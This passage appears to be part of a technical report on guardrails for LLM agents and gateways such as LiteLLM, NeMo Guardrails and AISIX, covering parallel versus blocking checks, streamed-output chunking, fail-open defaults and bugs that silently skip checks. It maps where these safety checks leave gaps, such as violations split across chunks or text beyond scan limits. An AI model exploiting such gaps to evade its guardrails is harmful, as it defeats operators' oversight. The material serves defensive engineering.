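OpenAI eventually made the order configurable but kept the default. OpenAI's *Releases* does not list the setting under version 0.4.2 (October 2025), but the SDK's JavaScript guide documented it by March 2026. With `run_in_parallel=False` in Python, or `runInParallel: false` in JavaScript, the guardrail finishes before the agent starts. If the guardrail blocks the request, the main model uses no tokens and the agent runs no tools.

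OpenAI also fixed the parallel mode in version 0.8.0, released in early 2026. The SDK now cancels the model task when a parallel input guardrail trips, which suggests that earlier versions could leave it running. However, the same release moved synchronous Python tools onto worker threads, which keep running after the task that started them is cancelled, so if the refund function is already running in one, it will finish.

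OpenAI now recommends blocking execution when the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high, and uses blocking in its sample code. DEENUU1's (2026) proposal for guardrails in Pydantic AI, another agent framework, made blocking the default and parallel execution optional. Blocking is the better default for agents with tools because developers will notice that it slows the agent, but they may not notice that checks are running in parallel until a tool has done something it shouldn't have.

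### Holding back the response

LiteLLM's `during_call` mode also starts the guardrail and the model together, but LiteLLM holds the response, including any tool calls, until the check completes. In the refund example, the model's request for the refund would reach the gateway after 0.8 seconds, and the gateway would hold it until the guardrail blocked it at 1.5 seconds. The shop's agent framework would never receive the call.

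Speculative generation in NeMo Guardrails works similarly. The input rails run in parallel with the main model, and if a rail blocks the input, the toolkit discards whatever the model has generated. According to NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation*, setting `speculative_generation: True` under `rails.input` enables this. Output rails still run after the model has finished, so with a 3-second model and a 0.4-second rail on each side, the total time falls from 3.8 to 3.4 seconds.

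The feature requires IORails and works only when the answer is not streamed. When the application streams the answer, IORails runs the input rails before starting the model, according to NVIDIA's engine comparison. The shop is still protected in that case, but it saves no time.

Neither design can stop the prompt from reaching the model. If the shop must not send customers' phone numbers to an outside provider, blocking the request or masking the numbers during the call is too late. Tools that the provider runs on its own servers, such as a hosted web search, can also run before the gateway has any response to hold back.

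Still, for ordinary function tools, holding the response gives most of the speed of a parallel check and keeps the agent from issuing a refund before the input check finishes. A shop that uses the OpenAI Agents SDK can do this by moving the input check into a gateway in `during_call` mode. The SDK then receives no tool call until the gateway has checked the prompt that led to it.

Developers who build their own parallel check must make sure it stops the agent. *Interrupt parallel branch execution* (gui) is a question about LangGraph, LangChain's library for running an agent as a graph of steps. The user's agent was streaming text to the client while a separate step checked for prompt injection. According to the reply, the guardrail step has to raise an exception, which makes LangGraph cancel the steps still running beside it. Storing "blocked" in the conversation's state would not cancel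 them.

### Checking an answer while the customer reads it

An output check cannot start before the model has written something. NeMo Guardrails handles streamed answers by checking them in chunks, and three settings control the process:

- `chunk_size` is the number of tokens the toolkit collects before each check. The default is 200.
- `context_size` is the number of tokens from the previous chunk that the detector reads again. The default is 50.
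- `stream_first` determines whether the customer receives a chunk before or after its check. The default is `True`, which means before.

Chunked checking is off by default. If output rails are configured but chunked checking is off, the streaming method raises an error instead of streaming without the rails.

With the default values, a 1,000-token answer goes through five checks:

| Check | New tokens | Tokens the detector reads |
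|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–200 | 1–200 |
| 2 | 201–400 | 151–400 |
| 3 | 401–600 | 351–600 |
| 4 | 601–800 | 551–800 |
| 5 | 801–1,000 | 751–1,000 |

The diagram in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* shows the 50 repeated tokens added to the 200 new ones. tgasser-nv (2026), who added these checks to IORails, describes the same window, an overlap plus a full chunk, in *feat(iorails): IORails support for streaming output rails*. The detector therefore reads 1,200 tokens in total.

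If the repeated tokens counted towards the next 200 instead, each later check would cover only 150 new tokens, and the answer would need seven checks. NVIDIA's class reference, *nemoguardrails.rails.llm.buffer*, does not rule this out. It also describes the buffer as counting pieces of text from the model, and a backend may put several tokens in one piece. An operator who pays per check can settle both points by counting the detector calls for one long answer.

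#### How much the customer sees before a block

Suppose the answer breaks a rule at token 230. With `stream_first: True`, the customer receives tokens 1 to 200, which pass the first check, and then tokens 201 to 400 before the second check runs and blocks the answer. By then, the customer has received the violation and up to 170 tokens after it. If the violation is in the last chunk, the customer receives the entire answer before the check blocks it.

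With `stream_first: False`, the second check runs before the customer gets tokens 201 to 400, so the answer stops after token 200. This mode withholds only the new tokens in each check, although NVIDIA says the user never sees blocked content. A forbidden sentence that runs from token 190 to token 210 may pass the first check, which covers only its beginning. The second check covers the whole sentence and blocks it, but the customer has already received its first 11 tokens.

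The default also saves less time than its name suggests. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* describes tokens as reaching the user while the model generates them, but in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemoguardrails.rails.llm.llmrails*, from version 0.21.0, the toolkit waits for a full chunk in either mode. At 50 tokens per second, the first chunk takes four seconds to fill. If the detector needs a tenth of a second, the user sees the first words after 4.0 seconds when the toolkit sends text before the check, and after 4.1 seconds when it sends text afterward. Generation continues during each check, so these delays do not add up as long as the detector keeps pace with the model. An operator with a fast detector therefore has little reason to keep the default.

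Shortening the wait takes smaller chunks, which give the detector less to read each time. NVIDIA's documentation has samples for both priorities:

| Sample | `chunk_size` / `context_size` | Checks per 1,000 tokens | Most new text sent before its check | Longest passage certain to fit in one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 200 / 50 | 5 | 200 tokens | 51 tokens |
| Low latency | 50 / 20 | 20 | 50 tokens | 21 tokens |
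| Safety first | 300 / 75 | 4 | None | 76 tokens |

An automated summary of tgasser-nv's pull request lists a change to one of the project's example configurations, from 200 and 50 to 5 and 1. The new values may suit a quick test, but an operator who copied them would run 200 checks per 1,000 tokens, each on at most six tokens.

#### Violations that fall between chunks

The last column follows from the overlap. With the default values, a passage of up to 51 tokens always fits inside at least one check, and a passage of more than 250 tokens never does. Whether a passage of intermediate length fits depends on where the chunk boundary falls.

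Suppose an answer names another customer at token 100 and gives that person's street address at token 230. The detector checks the name and address in separate chunks, and each chunk looks harmless alone, so both pass. In the 0.21.0 source code, the detector gets the customer's latest question with each chunk, but not the earlier parts of the answer.

The same gap can cause false alarms. If the model writes "Never do any of the following" at token 140 and starts a list of dangerous mistakes at token 205, the second check reads the list without the warning.

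A longer overlap reduces both errors. With `context_size` at 150, every passage of up to 151 tokens fits in one check, and the detector reads 1,600 tokens instead of 1,200. To find problems spread over a whole answer, the operator needs one more check after the last chunk. That check runs after the customer has seen the text, but it can still flag the conversation for staff or tell the application to replace the text on the screen.

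#### What happens after a block

When a rail blocks a chunk, the toolkit puts a JSON error object into the stream and stops sending the answer. It does not remove text already delivered, which NVIDIA leaves to the application. The application also has to recognise the error, because it arrives as ordinary text. NVIDIA's sample code prints every chunk as it arrives, so it would show the customer the offending passage followed by a line of JSON.

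In version 0.21.0, a block on LLMRails doesn't stop the main model either. The code waits for the generation task to finish, so the shop still pays for the remaining tokens even if the block comes after the first chunk.

Masking does not work in this version's streaming loop, which checks only whether each rail blocks and then sends the original chunk. A rail that replaces phone numbers would have no effect on a streamed answer. With `stream_first: True`, no version could mask in time because the customer receives the text before the rails run.

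### Which checks must finish first

A check can run alongside the model as long as the check finishes before the system does anything irreversible. If the check fails, the system must be able to discard everything that has happened so far.

| What may happen before the verdict | Can the operator undo it? | When the check should run |
|---|---|---|
| The model generates text that nobody has received | Yes, at the cost of the tokens | In parallel |
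| The prompt goes to an outside provider | No | Masking and privacy checks first |
| A tool reads the shop's own database | Usually, by discarding the result | In parallel |
| The customer reads part of the answer | Only partly | First, if reading the text could do harm |
| A tool pays, sends, deletes or runs a command | Often not | First, on the call itself |

A tool that only reads can still belong in the last row. A web search, for example, sends its query to a third-party server, and the query may contain a customer's name.

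The shop could satisfy the last row by making its input guardrail blocking, but then every customer would wait for a check that matters only to the few who trigger a refund. If the refund function instead has its own tool guardrail or approval step that finishes before any money moves, the shop can leave a general input check running in parallel, so customers asking where their parcel is don't have to wait for it.

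## What happens when a check cannot finish

A guardrail on the shop's refund function stops a wrong refund only if its detector returns a judgement. If the detector is down, the software that called it has to allow or block the refund without that judgement. Most projects have a setting for which to do, but their defaults differ, and the setting may not cover every way a check can fail.

### Four kinds of failure

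Suppose the shop's gateway sends each customer message to a detector on another machine and waits up to five seconds for the reply.

| Failure | What goes wrong | What the customer gets if the gateway fails open | What the customer gets if it fails closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable | The detector is restarting and refuses the connection | An ordinary answer | An error, almost at once |
| Timeout | The detector accepts the message but does not reply in time | An ordinary answer, five seconds late | An error after five seconds |
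| Error | The detector replies with an HTTP error, such as 500 or 429 (too many requests) | An ordinary answer | An error |
| Unparseable reply | The detector's reply is not in the expected format | An ordinary answer | An error, if the gateway recognises the reply as invalid |

Unlike the others, the last failure can be detected only if the gateway checks the reply's format. A policy that only searches for the word "unsafe" lets an empty reply through, so the gateway never applies its failure setting.

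When a gateway fails closed, the application needs to distinguish a detected violation from a failed check, because only the failed check is worth retrying. In LiteLLM's integration with Prisma AIRS, a detection service from Palo Alto Networks, blocked content returns HTTP 400 and a failed check returns 500, according to LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS*. AISIX returns 422 for both, but in API7's example, the response to an incomplete check includes the code `guardrail_unavailable` and a message giving the cause. Fiddler's *LiteLLM Guardrails*, a guide from a company that sells a detection service, reports that LiteLLM versions below 1.87.0 returned 500 even for ordinary blocks, which makes the two cases harder to tell apart.

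When the check is on the model's answer, failing closed also wastes the money the shop has already paid for that answer. The block may also come too late, because LiteLLM by default streams an answer to the client before a `post_call` check of this kind finishes. A block can then only add an error after text the customer has already read.

Retries can resolve some failures before either policy applies. LiteLLM's `num_retries` setting resends a check up to five times after a timeout or a lost connection. Each attempt gets the full timeout, so a check with a five-second limit and one retry can take ten seconds. LiteLLM does not retry refused connections or HTTP errors, and it recommends retries only for detectors that can safely receive the same text twice.

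### Defaults

LiteLLM's Generic Guardrail API has two settings for failed checks, and both block the request by default. The first, `unreachable_fallback`, covers network errors, timeouts and the HTTP codes 502, 503 and 504. The second, `fail_on_error`, covers any error, including a malformed reply. A request proceeds after a failure if either setting allows it, so `fail_on_error: false` lets requests through after any error, regardless of `unreachable_fallback`. Neither setting overrides a valid BLOCKED verdict.

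Setting only `unreachable_fallback` to `fail_open` is a reasonable compromise, because outages usually end without a configuration change, whereas a malformed reply often means that something is misconfigured and every later request will fail too. The Prisma AIRS integration makes a similar distinction. Even when the operator chooses to fail open, it lets requests through only after temporary failures such as timeouts and rate limits, and still blocks them if the API key is rejected or the security profile is invalid.

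Some projects fail open by default. Tailscale's *Guardrails* describes this default for its Aperture gateway, which can instead return HTTP 503. Cisco's *Fail modes* covers DefenseClaw, which adds checks to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. DefenseClaw has separate settings for an unreachable service and an invalid reply, and both are open by default. Penserai's *LLM Guardrails* describes a small gateway with a single setting, closed by default, for all four kinds of failure.

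| Software | Setting | Failures it covers | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM Generic Guardrail API | `unreachable_fallback` | Network errors, timeouts, HTTP 502, 503 and 504 | Closed |
| LiteLLM Generic Guardrail API | `fail_on_error` | Any guardrail error | Closed |
| LiteLLM with Prisma AIRS | `fallback_on_error` | Temporary failures | Closed |
| AISIX since 0.11.0 | `fail_open`, `output_fail_open` | Detector failures and content that AISIX cannot read | Closed |
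| Penserai's gateway | `fail_open` | Timeouts, HTTP failures, parsing errors, rate limits | Closed |
| Fiddler's detection service | `failure_mode` | Failures inside the service | Open |
| Tailscale Aperture | `fail_policy` | Unreachable detector or an error from it | Open |
| Cisco DefenseClaw | `DEFENSECLAW_STRICT_AVAILABILITY` | Unreachable service or HTTP 5xx | Open |
| Cisco DefenseClaw | `hook_fail_mode` | HTTP 4xx, malformed JSON, missing verdict | Open |
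| OpenAI Guardrails library | `raise_guardrail_errors` | Any failure to run a guardrail | Open |

DefenseClaw also has older settings, such as `claude_code.fail_mode`, that default to `closed`, but the scripts that run the checks ignore them. An operator who reads only those settings would therefore think that DefenseClaw fails closed, but it actually fails open.

#### AISIX changed its default

AISIX failed open by default until version 0.11.0, which API7 released on 28 August 2026. Before then, if the configuration file omitted `fail_open`, the open-source gateway sent requests to the model unchecked whenever a detector was down. With the same file, the new version blocks those requests. The paid edition had always stored an explicit value, so its existing guardrails did not change.

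Upgrading AISIX can also weaken protection if a forgotten `fail_open: true` remains on a keyword or personal-data guardrail. Older versions ignored the setting for these guardrails because they run inside the gateway and call no outside detector. Newer versions apply it when the gateway cannot parse or decode the content it is supposed to check, so that content now gets through.

If AISIX is holding back a streamed answer and finds nothing in it that it can scan, it refuses the answer regardless of the setting.

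Operators can test a guardrail in AISIX's monitor mode, which records violations without blocking them. If the detector is unreachable in this mode, AISIX records the failure and lets the request continue. But if AISIX cannot read the request body, it still refuses the request unless `fail_open` is true.

### "Fail-Safe Mode" in the OpenAI Guardrails library

By default, the OpenAI Guardrails library lets the application continue when a guardrail fails to run, which it calls "Fail-Safe Mode". The library sets `tripwire_triggered` to false, the same value it gives when a check finds no violation. The name is misleading for anyone who knows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system denies access unless it has been explicitly permitted.

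OpenAI's *Quickstart* gives the example of an invalid model name, which is worse than an outage because it lasts until someone fixes it. If the shop's developer mistypes the name of the model that detects jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules), the guardrail fails on every request. Every result then has `tripwire_triggered` set to false, and the shop appears to have no jailbreak attempts.

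Setting `raise_guardrail_errors=True` in Python makes the library raise an exception instead. OpenAI's TypeScript version has the same option and also fails open by default. This exception is separate from the one raised for a violation, so the application has to handle both.

OpenAI had not changed the default by February 2026. Its package listing for version 0.2.1 still labels the Python library a preview, so the library's behaviour may change. A change to the default would not affect an application that sets the option explicitly.

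A library can fail open and still report the failure. Mend's *Error handling* describes a guardrail library with the same `raise_guardrail_errors` option and default, but its result also has an `execution_failed` field. The shop could use that field to let harmless questions through during an outage but refuse to issue refunds until the check worked again.

### A closed gateway in front of an open detector

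A detection service is often a web server that calls its own models, so a check can fail at two levels. The gateway's failure settings cover problems in reaching the server and reading its reply, but not a model failure when the server still replies normally.

Fiddler's integration with LiteLLM shows how content can pass as a result. Suppose the shop uses it to mask personal data before the model call. The configuration sets both of LiteLLM's failure settings to their strict values:

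```yaml
guardrails:
  - guardrail_name: fiddler
    litellm_params:
      guardrail: generic_guardrail_api
      mode: pre_call
      default_on: true
      api_base: https://fiddler.example/v3/guardrails/litellm
      unreachable_fallback: fail_closed
      fail_on_error: true
      additional_provider_specific_params:
        pii:
          enabled: true
```

It omits Fiddler's own `failure_mode` setting, which defaults to open. Suppose a customer writes, "My new number is 555-0142. Can you add it to order 4417?" Fiddler's server is running, but its model for detecting personal data has stalled.

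1. LiteLLM sends the message to Fiddler's server, which accepts it.
2. The server calls the detection model and gets no reply before its time limit.
3. Because `failure_mode` is open, the server logs the failure and returns HTTP 200 with the action NONE.
4. LiteLLM receives a valid reply on time, so neither of its failure settings applies.
5. LiteLLM forwards the message unchanged, and the model provider receives the phone number.

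LiteLLM's logs would show nothing wrong. Retries would not help either, because LiteLLM has no failure to retry.

| Failure | Setting that decides | Result with this configuration |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM cannot reach Fiddler's server | `unreachable_fallback` | Blocked |
| The server returns HTTP 500 or malformed JSON | `fail_on_error` | Blocked |
| The detection model times out or returns an error | `failure_mode` | Passes unchecked |
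| The message text exceeds the scan limit | `failure_mode` | The excess passes unchecked |

When a detection model is slow, the result also depends on which timer runs out first. An older edition of Fiddler's guide lists server limits of 10 seconds for a detection model and 12 seconds for the whole check. If the shop sets LiteLLM's own timeout to 5 seconds, LiteLLM stops waiting before the server replies and blocks the request under `unreachable_fallback`. The shorter timeout is not a reliable fix, because a model that returns an error immediately would still produce NONE.

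The scan limit matters most in long conversations. By default, Fiddler scans up to 50,000 characters per request and prioritizes the newest text. The shop's application resends the whole conversation each time, including the customer's original phone number. Fiddler masks the number on every call early in the conversation. Once newer text fills the limit, Fiddler skips the old message, and the number goes to the model provider unmasked. If tool-call arguments do not fit within the limit, Fiddler blocks the request instead of skipping them.

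Setting `failure_mode: closed`, as Fiddler's quick-start configuration does, fixes both problems. However, Fiddler will then block conversations that exceed the limit, so the shop may also have to raise the limit or shorten the history it sends.

LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 accept `fail_on_error` but ignore it. These versions fail closed, so this mainly affects operators who wanted to fail open, and they would find out when LiteLLM blocked their traffic during an outage.

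### What NeMo Guardrails 0.24.0 fixed

In NeMo Guardrails, some failures had counted as passes without any setting that said so. NVIDIA corrected several of these in version 0.24.0.

Content-safety rails now report an error when they cannot parse a classifier's reply, where they could previously return a pass.

Version 0.24.1 added support for the reply format of Nemotron 3.5, one of NVIDIA's model families. An operator who used Nemotron 3.5 as a classifier on 0.24.0 would probably have got errors and looked for the cause, but on an earlier version the unsupported format could have gone unnoticed.

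The server's checks-only route, `/v1/checks`, now returns HTTP 422 instead of a pass when the requested rails cannot run, for example when a caller asks for output rails but sends only a user message. The Python method `check()` lacks this fix and can still return `PASSED` in that case on IORails.

Streaming output rails now also fail closed when the function behind a rail fails, which stops the rest of the answer but cannot take back text already sent. With the default `stream_first: True`, if the detector fails on the second chunk, the customer has already received up to 400 tokens, half of them unchecked.

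The release also made IORails distinguish a policy block from a rail that failed to run. Without this distinction, an operator who sees a sudden rise in blocks cannot tell whether the cause is an attack or a broken detector.

### When to fail open

The case for failing open is that a guardrail should not take down the service it protects. Suppose the shop's detector is available 99.5% of the time, so it is down for about 3.6 hours in a 30-day month. If the shop gets 1,000 messages an hour, 3,600 arrive during those hours. If 1% of them are harmful, failing closed refuses 3,564 harmless messages to stop 36 harmful ones. For developers' tools, Cisco similarly considers a brief gap in checking better than an agent that stops working because a background service restarted.

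This calculation counts all 36 harmful messages as equally bad, but one of them might trigger a refund or send a customer's card number to an outside company. It also leaves out the effect of content on failures. Long or unusual inputs are more likely to exceed a time or length limit, and the sender controls the input. A gateway that fails open is therefore most likely to skip the check on some of the text where it matters most. Rejecting requests longer than the detector can handle removes part of this problem.

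The operator can also reduce downtime instead of accepting unchecked traffic. Running a second copy of the detector and retrying with short timeouts both help with outages. A simple pattern check inside the gateway can keep running when the main detector is down, though it will miss more.

Cisco recommends different settings for different deployments of DefenseClaw:

| Deployment | Service unreachable | Invalid reply |
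|---|---|---|
| Developer's laptop | Open | Open |
| Automated build system | Open | Open |
| Production for one customer, best effort | Open | Open |
| Production for one customer, strict | Open | Closed |
| Regulated service with many customers | Closed | Closed |

The advice for laptops is sensible because a developer is there to read the warning and can often undo the damage. It is less convincing for build systems, where nobody may be watching when the warning appears, and a stopped build usually does little harm because somebody can run it again later. Failing closed would be the better default there, especially if the agent has access to passwords or can publish software.

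Even within one application, whether a check should fail open or closed depends on what it protects. The shop could let its topic filter fail open, since the worst result is an off-topic answer. Its personal-data mask should fail closed if the model runs at an outside provider. The guardrail on the refund function should also fail closed, because an outage would delay refunds but customers could still ask about their orders.

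Wherever the shop fails open, it needs a record of each unchecked request. LiteLLM's generic API writes a critical-level log entry with the call's ID, and its Prisma AIRS integration adds `:unscanned` to the guardrail's name in the response header. AISIX stores the reason for the first bypass in the usage record, for example `lakera_timeout`, and counts bypasses in a metric. API7's *Guardrail Policy Behavior* describes a separate metric that labels failed checks by cause, so operators can distinguish outages from policy blocks even when AISIX fails closed. An alert on these records can notify the shop within minutes that its detector is down. It cannot detect a failure like the one inside Fiddler's server, which reaches the gateway as a normal verdict, so the shop also has to monitor the detection service's own logs.

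## Settings and code paths that leave a check off without warning

Settings such as `fail_on_error` matter only if a gateway calls a detector and something goes wrong. But a gateway may never call the detector, or may call it without any text to check. In both cases, the detector is running, the configuration looks right and customers get ordinary answers. Most of the documented cases come from LiteLLM, whose release notes describe such faults in detail, so other gateways do not necessarily have fewer.

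### Code that decides not to run the check

LiteLLM labels each request with a call type before passing it to its hooks, so that a hook for chat messages can ignore a request for an image. Eric-c (2026), in *litellm <= 1.82.5 Incorrect Authorization (CWE-863)*, reported that two hooks tested for the wrong label. One belongs to the paid edition and blocks messages that contain words from the operator's list. The other sends messages to Azure Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service. Both depended on this comparison:

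```python
if call_type == "completion":
    ...  # check the message
```

Ordinary chat requests carried the label `acompletion` (the "a" stands for asynchronous), so the comparison was always false and both hooks exited without reading the message. When Eric-c listed a forbidden word and sent it through the gateway, LiteLLM did not block it and the model answered as usual.

Eric-c submitted the report to VulDB, a vulnerability database, on 23 April 2026, and it became public as CVE-2026-12797 in June. According to Eric-c, every ordinary chat request skipped both hooks. VulDB's *BerriAI litellm Completions banned_keywords.py async_pre_call_hook authorization* (2026) instead attributes the fault to manipulation of the prompt, which implies that an attacker had to craft one. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12797* repeats the wording about manipulation but adds the more useful point that administrators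 believe their checks are active when none run.

It is unclear which release fixed the fault. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-51211 · Berriai · Litellm* (2026) recommends version 1.82.6 or later, but this may just be the next number after the last version known to be affected. VulDB's record mentions no fix, and the field for a fixed version in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12797 litellm* (2026) was still empty on 23 June. LiteLLM's *v1.90.4* release notes mention in passing that Azure Content Safety already inspects chat completions, which suggests the Azure check works in that version, but they do not mention the banned-word hook. Operators can test the banned-word hook by adding a harmless word to the list and sending it through the gateway. They can test the Azure hook by sending a message through the gateway that Azure flags when called directly.

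Developers could easily repeat the mistake in their own hooks. In November 2026, the sample code in LiteLLM's *Modify / Reject Incoming Requests* still listed `completion` among the possible call types but not `acompletion`. A hook is safer if it lists the call types to skip and checks everything else, because an unfamiliar label then leads to an unnecessary check instead of a missed one.

LiteLLM also skipped output guardrails set on a model when the caller asked for a complete answer rather than a streamed one. An operator can list guardrail names under a model, and LiteLLM has to copy those names into the request's metadata before it decides which guardrails to run. After a user reported that guardrails set this way had no effect, a first fix covered only checks before the model call. michelligabriele (2026) found in *fix(proxy): model-level guardrails not executing for non-streaming post_call*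 that LiteLLM also copied the names for output checks on streamed answers, but not for output checks on complete ones. Five added lines, merged on 18 March 2026, fixed the remaining case.

An operator could easily have missed this in a quick test. The guardrail ran on complete answers if the request named it, so a test request that named it would have shown it working. The shop's application relied on the model's settings instead, so its complete answers would have gone unchecked.

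Adding one guardrail can also disable another. Suppose the shop gives one model both a pipeline that checks questions for prompt injection and a separate content filter for answers. The release-candidate notes for LiteLLM *v1.101.0rc1* describe a fault that would have kept the content filter from running, because LiteLLM did not restore the request's own list of guardrails after the pipeline allowed the request. The release restores the list when the pipeline finishes.

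### Text that the gateway does not extract

A detector can judge only the text that the gateway finds in a request, and each API format puts that text in a different place. On the shop's second model call, the order record with the courier's note is a tool result. API7 lists where AISIX looks for tool results in three common formats:

| Format | Where the order record is |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Chat Completions | A message with the role `tool` |
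| Anthropic Messages | A `tool_result` block |
| OpenAI Responses | A `function_call_output` item |

For some time, the shared code that extracts text for several LiteLLM guardrails did not recognise the items in a Responses request. The fault affected the integrations for Aim, Lakera's newer version, Cato, Lasso, Repello, IBM and Azure Content Safety, and the paid edition's secret detection. LiteLLM's *v1.91.3* describes these guardrails as "scanning an empty payload". If the shop had moved its agent framework from Chat Completions to Responses, its guardrails would no longer have checked the customer's question or the courier's note.

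This fault is harder to detect than a hook that never runs, because the guardrail did run, but its detector received no text and so flagged nothing. The response header that lists applied guardrails would presumably have included the guardrail's name. An operator could find the fault only by sending content that the detector should block.

LiteLLM maintains several release lines at once. It fixed the extraction code in version 1.90.4, but the 1.91 line did not get the same change until 1.91.3, so an operator who upgraded from 1.90.4 to 1.91.2 would have lost text inspection on the Responses API again. The release notes for both fixes describe the change as restoring coverage, so the inspection had presumably worked in some earlier version.

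On the Anthropic-format route, guardrails did not scan the system prompt at the top of the request before version 1.103.0. The operator usually writes that prompt, but it can also contain customer data. If the shop's application added the customer's name and phone number to it so that the assistant could greet the customer, a guardrail for personal data would mask the number in the customer's message but not in the system prompt.

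The fix also caused false alarms on long system prompts, which can lead operators to set `skip_system_message_in_guardrail`. Setting this flag for the whole gateway reopens the old gap for every guardrail that supports it. Setting it only on the filter that causes the false alarms is better, because the mask still scans the system prompt.

LiteLLM's notes for 1.101.0rc1 include two more cases:

- On the Anthropic-format route, guardrails that can judge images did not receive some of them properly and recorded a clean pass. The gateway now passes on images that the request gives as web addresses, and labels embedded ones with their type.
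- Guardrails in `pre_mcp_call` mode, which run before the gateway calls an MCP tool, did not receive the text of the tool's arguments. Personal data in the arguments went through unscanned. Presidio, Bedrock and other integrations now receive that text and can mask it.

A gateway can also extract the right text but mislabel it. Amazon's Bedrock guardrails can apply different rules to a model's input and output, for example by checking for people's names only in the output. In the pull request *fix(bedrock_guardrails): use Bedrock OUTPUT source for apply_guardrail when scanning model responses*, shivamrawat1 reports that one LiteLLM function labelled everything it sent to Bedrock as input, including the model's answers. Bedrock would then have checked those answers without applying output-only rules, such as a rule against names. The pull request proposes labelling answers as output.

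AISIX deliberately leaves a gap of this kind. When it holds back a streamed answer on the Responses or Anthropic Messages route, it relays any event that is valid JSON, even if it does not recognise the event's type and so cannot find the text inside. API7 chose this behaviour because refusing such events would cut off correct answers. If a provider introduces a new type of event that carries text, output guardrails will not check that text until API7 adds support for it.

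### Routes that guardrails skip

LiteLLM's pass-through endpoints forward a provider's own request format largely unchanged. Suppose the shop uses one to rank its help articles with a model from Cohere. The shop's configuration has a default-on guardrail for personal data, but LiteLLM's *Guardrails on Pass-Through Endpoints* states that guardrails are off on these endpoints unless the operator enables them. If a customer searches for "parcel for 555-0142", the phone number would therefore reach Cohere unchecked.

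To enable guardrails, the operator adds a block to the endpoint's own configuration:

```yaml
general_settings:
  pass_through_endpoints:
    - path: /help-search
      target: https://api.cohere.com/v1/rerank
      guardrails:
        personal-data-check:
```

The block adds a check and also brings in the guardrails that administrators have set for the caller's organisation, team and API key. If the block is missing or empty, none of these run. An operator who removes the last name from the block because the key already has its own guardrails would turn off the key's guardrails on this route too.

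By default, an enabled guardrail gets the entire request as text. This can cause false alarms, so an operator can list the fields to check. In LiteLLM's dashboard example, the guardrail checks only `query`, which leaves the rest of the request unchecked. Another example uses the expression `documents[*].text` to select the `text` field of each document. However, the documents in LiteLLM's sample request are plain strings without a `text` field, so the expression would match nothing. Operators who list fields should put test content in each one and confirm that the guardrail blocks it.

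AISIX covers its pass-through routes more broadly. Guardrails attached to the environment, a team or an API key also apply there, and AISIX scans the whole body if it does not recognise the format. However, its built-in guardrail for personal data cannot write masked text back into a provider's own format, so if a rule is set only to mask, the gateway forwards the original text. The Presidio and Lakera integrations block the request instead. Operators who use the built-in guardrail on these routes therefore have to set its rules to block.

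No guardrail in AISIX checks the Files routes, which applications use to upload, list, download and delete files at the provider. Even a guardrail that fails closed and applies to the whole environment skips them. API7 discloses this in its documentation, but the gateway's usage record for a file upload has empty guardrail fields and no marker for the missing check.

The gap matters most for batch jobs, in which a provider processes many prompts together at a lower price. Suppose the shop uploads a file with 5,000 customer complaints and asks a model to summarise them overnight. AISIX scans the request that starts the job, but in OpenAI's format this request only refers to the file by its ID, and AISIX does not scan the file itself. The summaries come back in another file, so output guardrails do not check them either. API7 recommends screening files before they reach the gateway. Operators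 who do not need the Files routes can also block those routes in a proxy.

### Settings that refer to nothing

According to LiteLLM's quick-start guide, the gateway has returned an HTTP 400 error since version 1.111.0 when an administrator gives an API key or a team a guardrail name that matches no existing guardrail. Earlier versions saved names without checking them. Because LiteLLM selects guardrails by name, a key with the misspelled entry `check-anwser` would have selected nothing. The key's settings would have shown a guardrail, but every request with that key would have run without the intended guardrail unless another setting selected it.

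LiteLLM's new validation checks only the names that an edit adds, so it catches typing errors, but a key that still holds the name of a deleted guardrail can be saved again without an error. For example, if someone replaces `check-answer` with a new guardrail called `check-answer-2` and deletes the old one, every key that refers to the old name loses its output check. Administrators can find such keys by comparing the guardrail names stored on each key with the list at `/v2/guardrails/list`.

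The published list of validated routes covers edits to keys, teams, users and projects, but not the `guardrails` field that an application sends with an ordinary request. A misspelled name in that field may still select no guardrail, and the same would happen if a client library dropped the field. An application that depends on a guardrail should check the response header for its name, or the operator should make the guardrail default-on so that it does not depend on the caller.

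Custom Python checks have a similar problem because LiteLLM accepts them under two settings that require different values. The operator has to name an instance that the code has already created under `callbacks`, but a class under `guardrails`, where LiteLLM creates the instance itself.

```yaml
litellm_settings:
  callbacks: shop_checks.refund_filter      # instance

guardrails:
  - guardrail_name: refund-filter
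    litellm_params:
      guardrail: shop_checks.RefundFilter   # class
      mode: pre_call
```

In older versions of LiteLLM, if an operator named the class under `callbacks`, the gateway started normally and served traffic but never ran the hooks, and it produced no error or log entry. LiteLLM now refuses to load such a configuration and identifies the faulty entry. Another mistake in this kind of code, writing a parallel check in an older form that accepts only two arguments, was always easy to find at the first test because it makes every request fail with an error.

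A guardrail can also fail to run because its integration does not support the configured mode. Before 1.101.0rc1, LiteLLM never called custom-code guardrails or Prisma AIRS in `logging_only` mode. An operator testing either one in that mode would have seen no false alarms and could have mistaken this for accuracy.

CrowdStrike's integration had the opposite problem. It ignored the configured mode and always checked both the request and the response. It now follows the configured mode. If the operator has turned on strict guardrail modes and configures a mode that this integration doesn't support, the gateway stops at startup.

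In AISIX, the dashboard form creates a guardrail and attaches it to the scope the operator selects. The Admin API creates the guardrail unattached, and a second request must attach it. A script that omits the second request leaves a guardrail that is enabled but inspects no traffic.

### Upgrades that narrow a check

An upgrade can also reduce what a working check covers. On some routes, AISIX used to scan the reasoning a model writes before its answer, as a side effect of how it extracted text. It no longer does so on its standard routes. If an operator's rule blocks a confidential project name, and the name appears in a model's reasoning but not in its final answer, the old version blocked the response on the affected routes and the new one lets it through. API7 suggests moving such rules to the input check, but that check reads reasoning only if a client sends it back with a later request.

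LiteLLM's secret detection became less sensitive in 1.101.0rc1. One of its tests measures entropy, roughly how random a string looks, and redacts strings above a threshold. The release raised the threshold from 3.0 to 4.5 because the old value also redacted harmless identifiers. That test would no longer redact a password in quotation marks that scores 4.0. Operators can restore the old value if they learn about the change, which is announced in one of 26 notices at the top of the release notes.

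### No verdict counts as permission

These faults have little in common technically, but in almost all of them the gateway let content through because no guardrail objected. In simplified form, a gateway with this rule does the following:

```python
if any(v == "block" for v in verdicts.values()):
    refuse()
```

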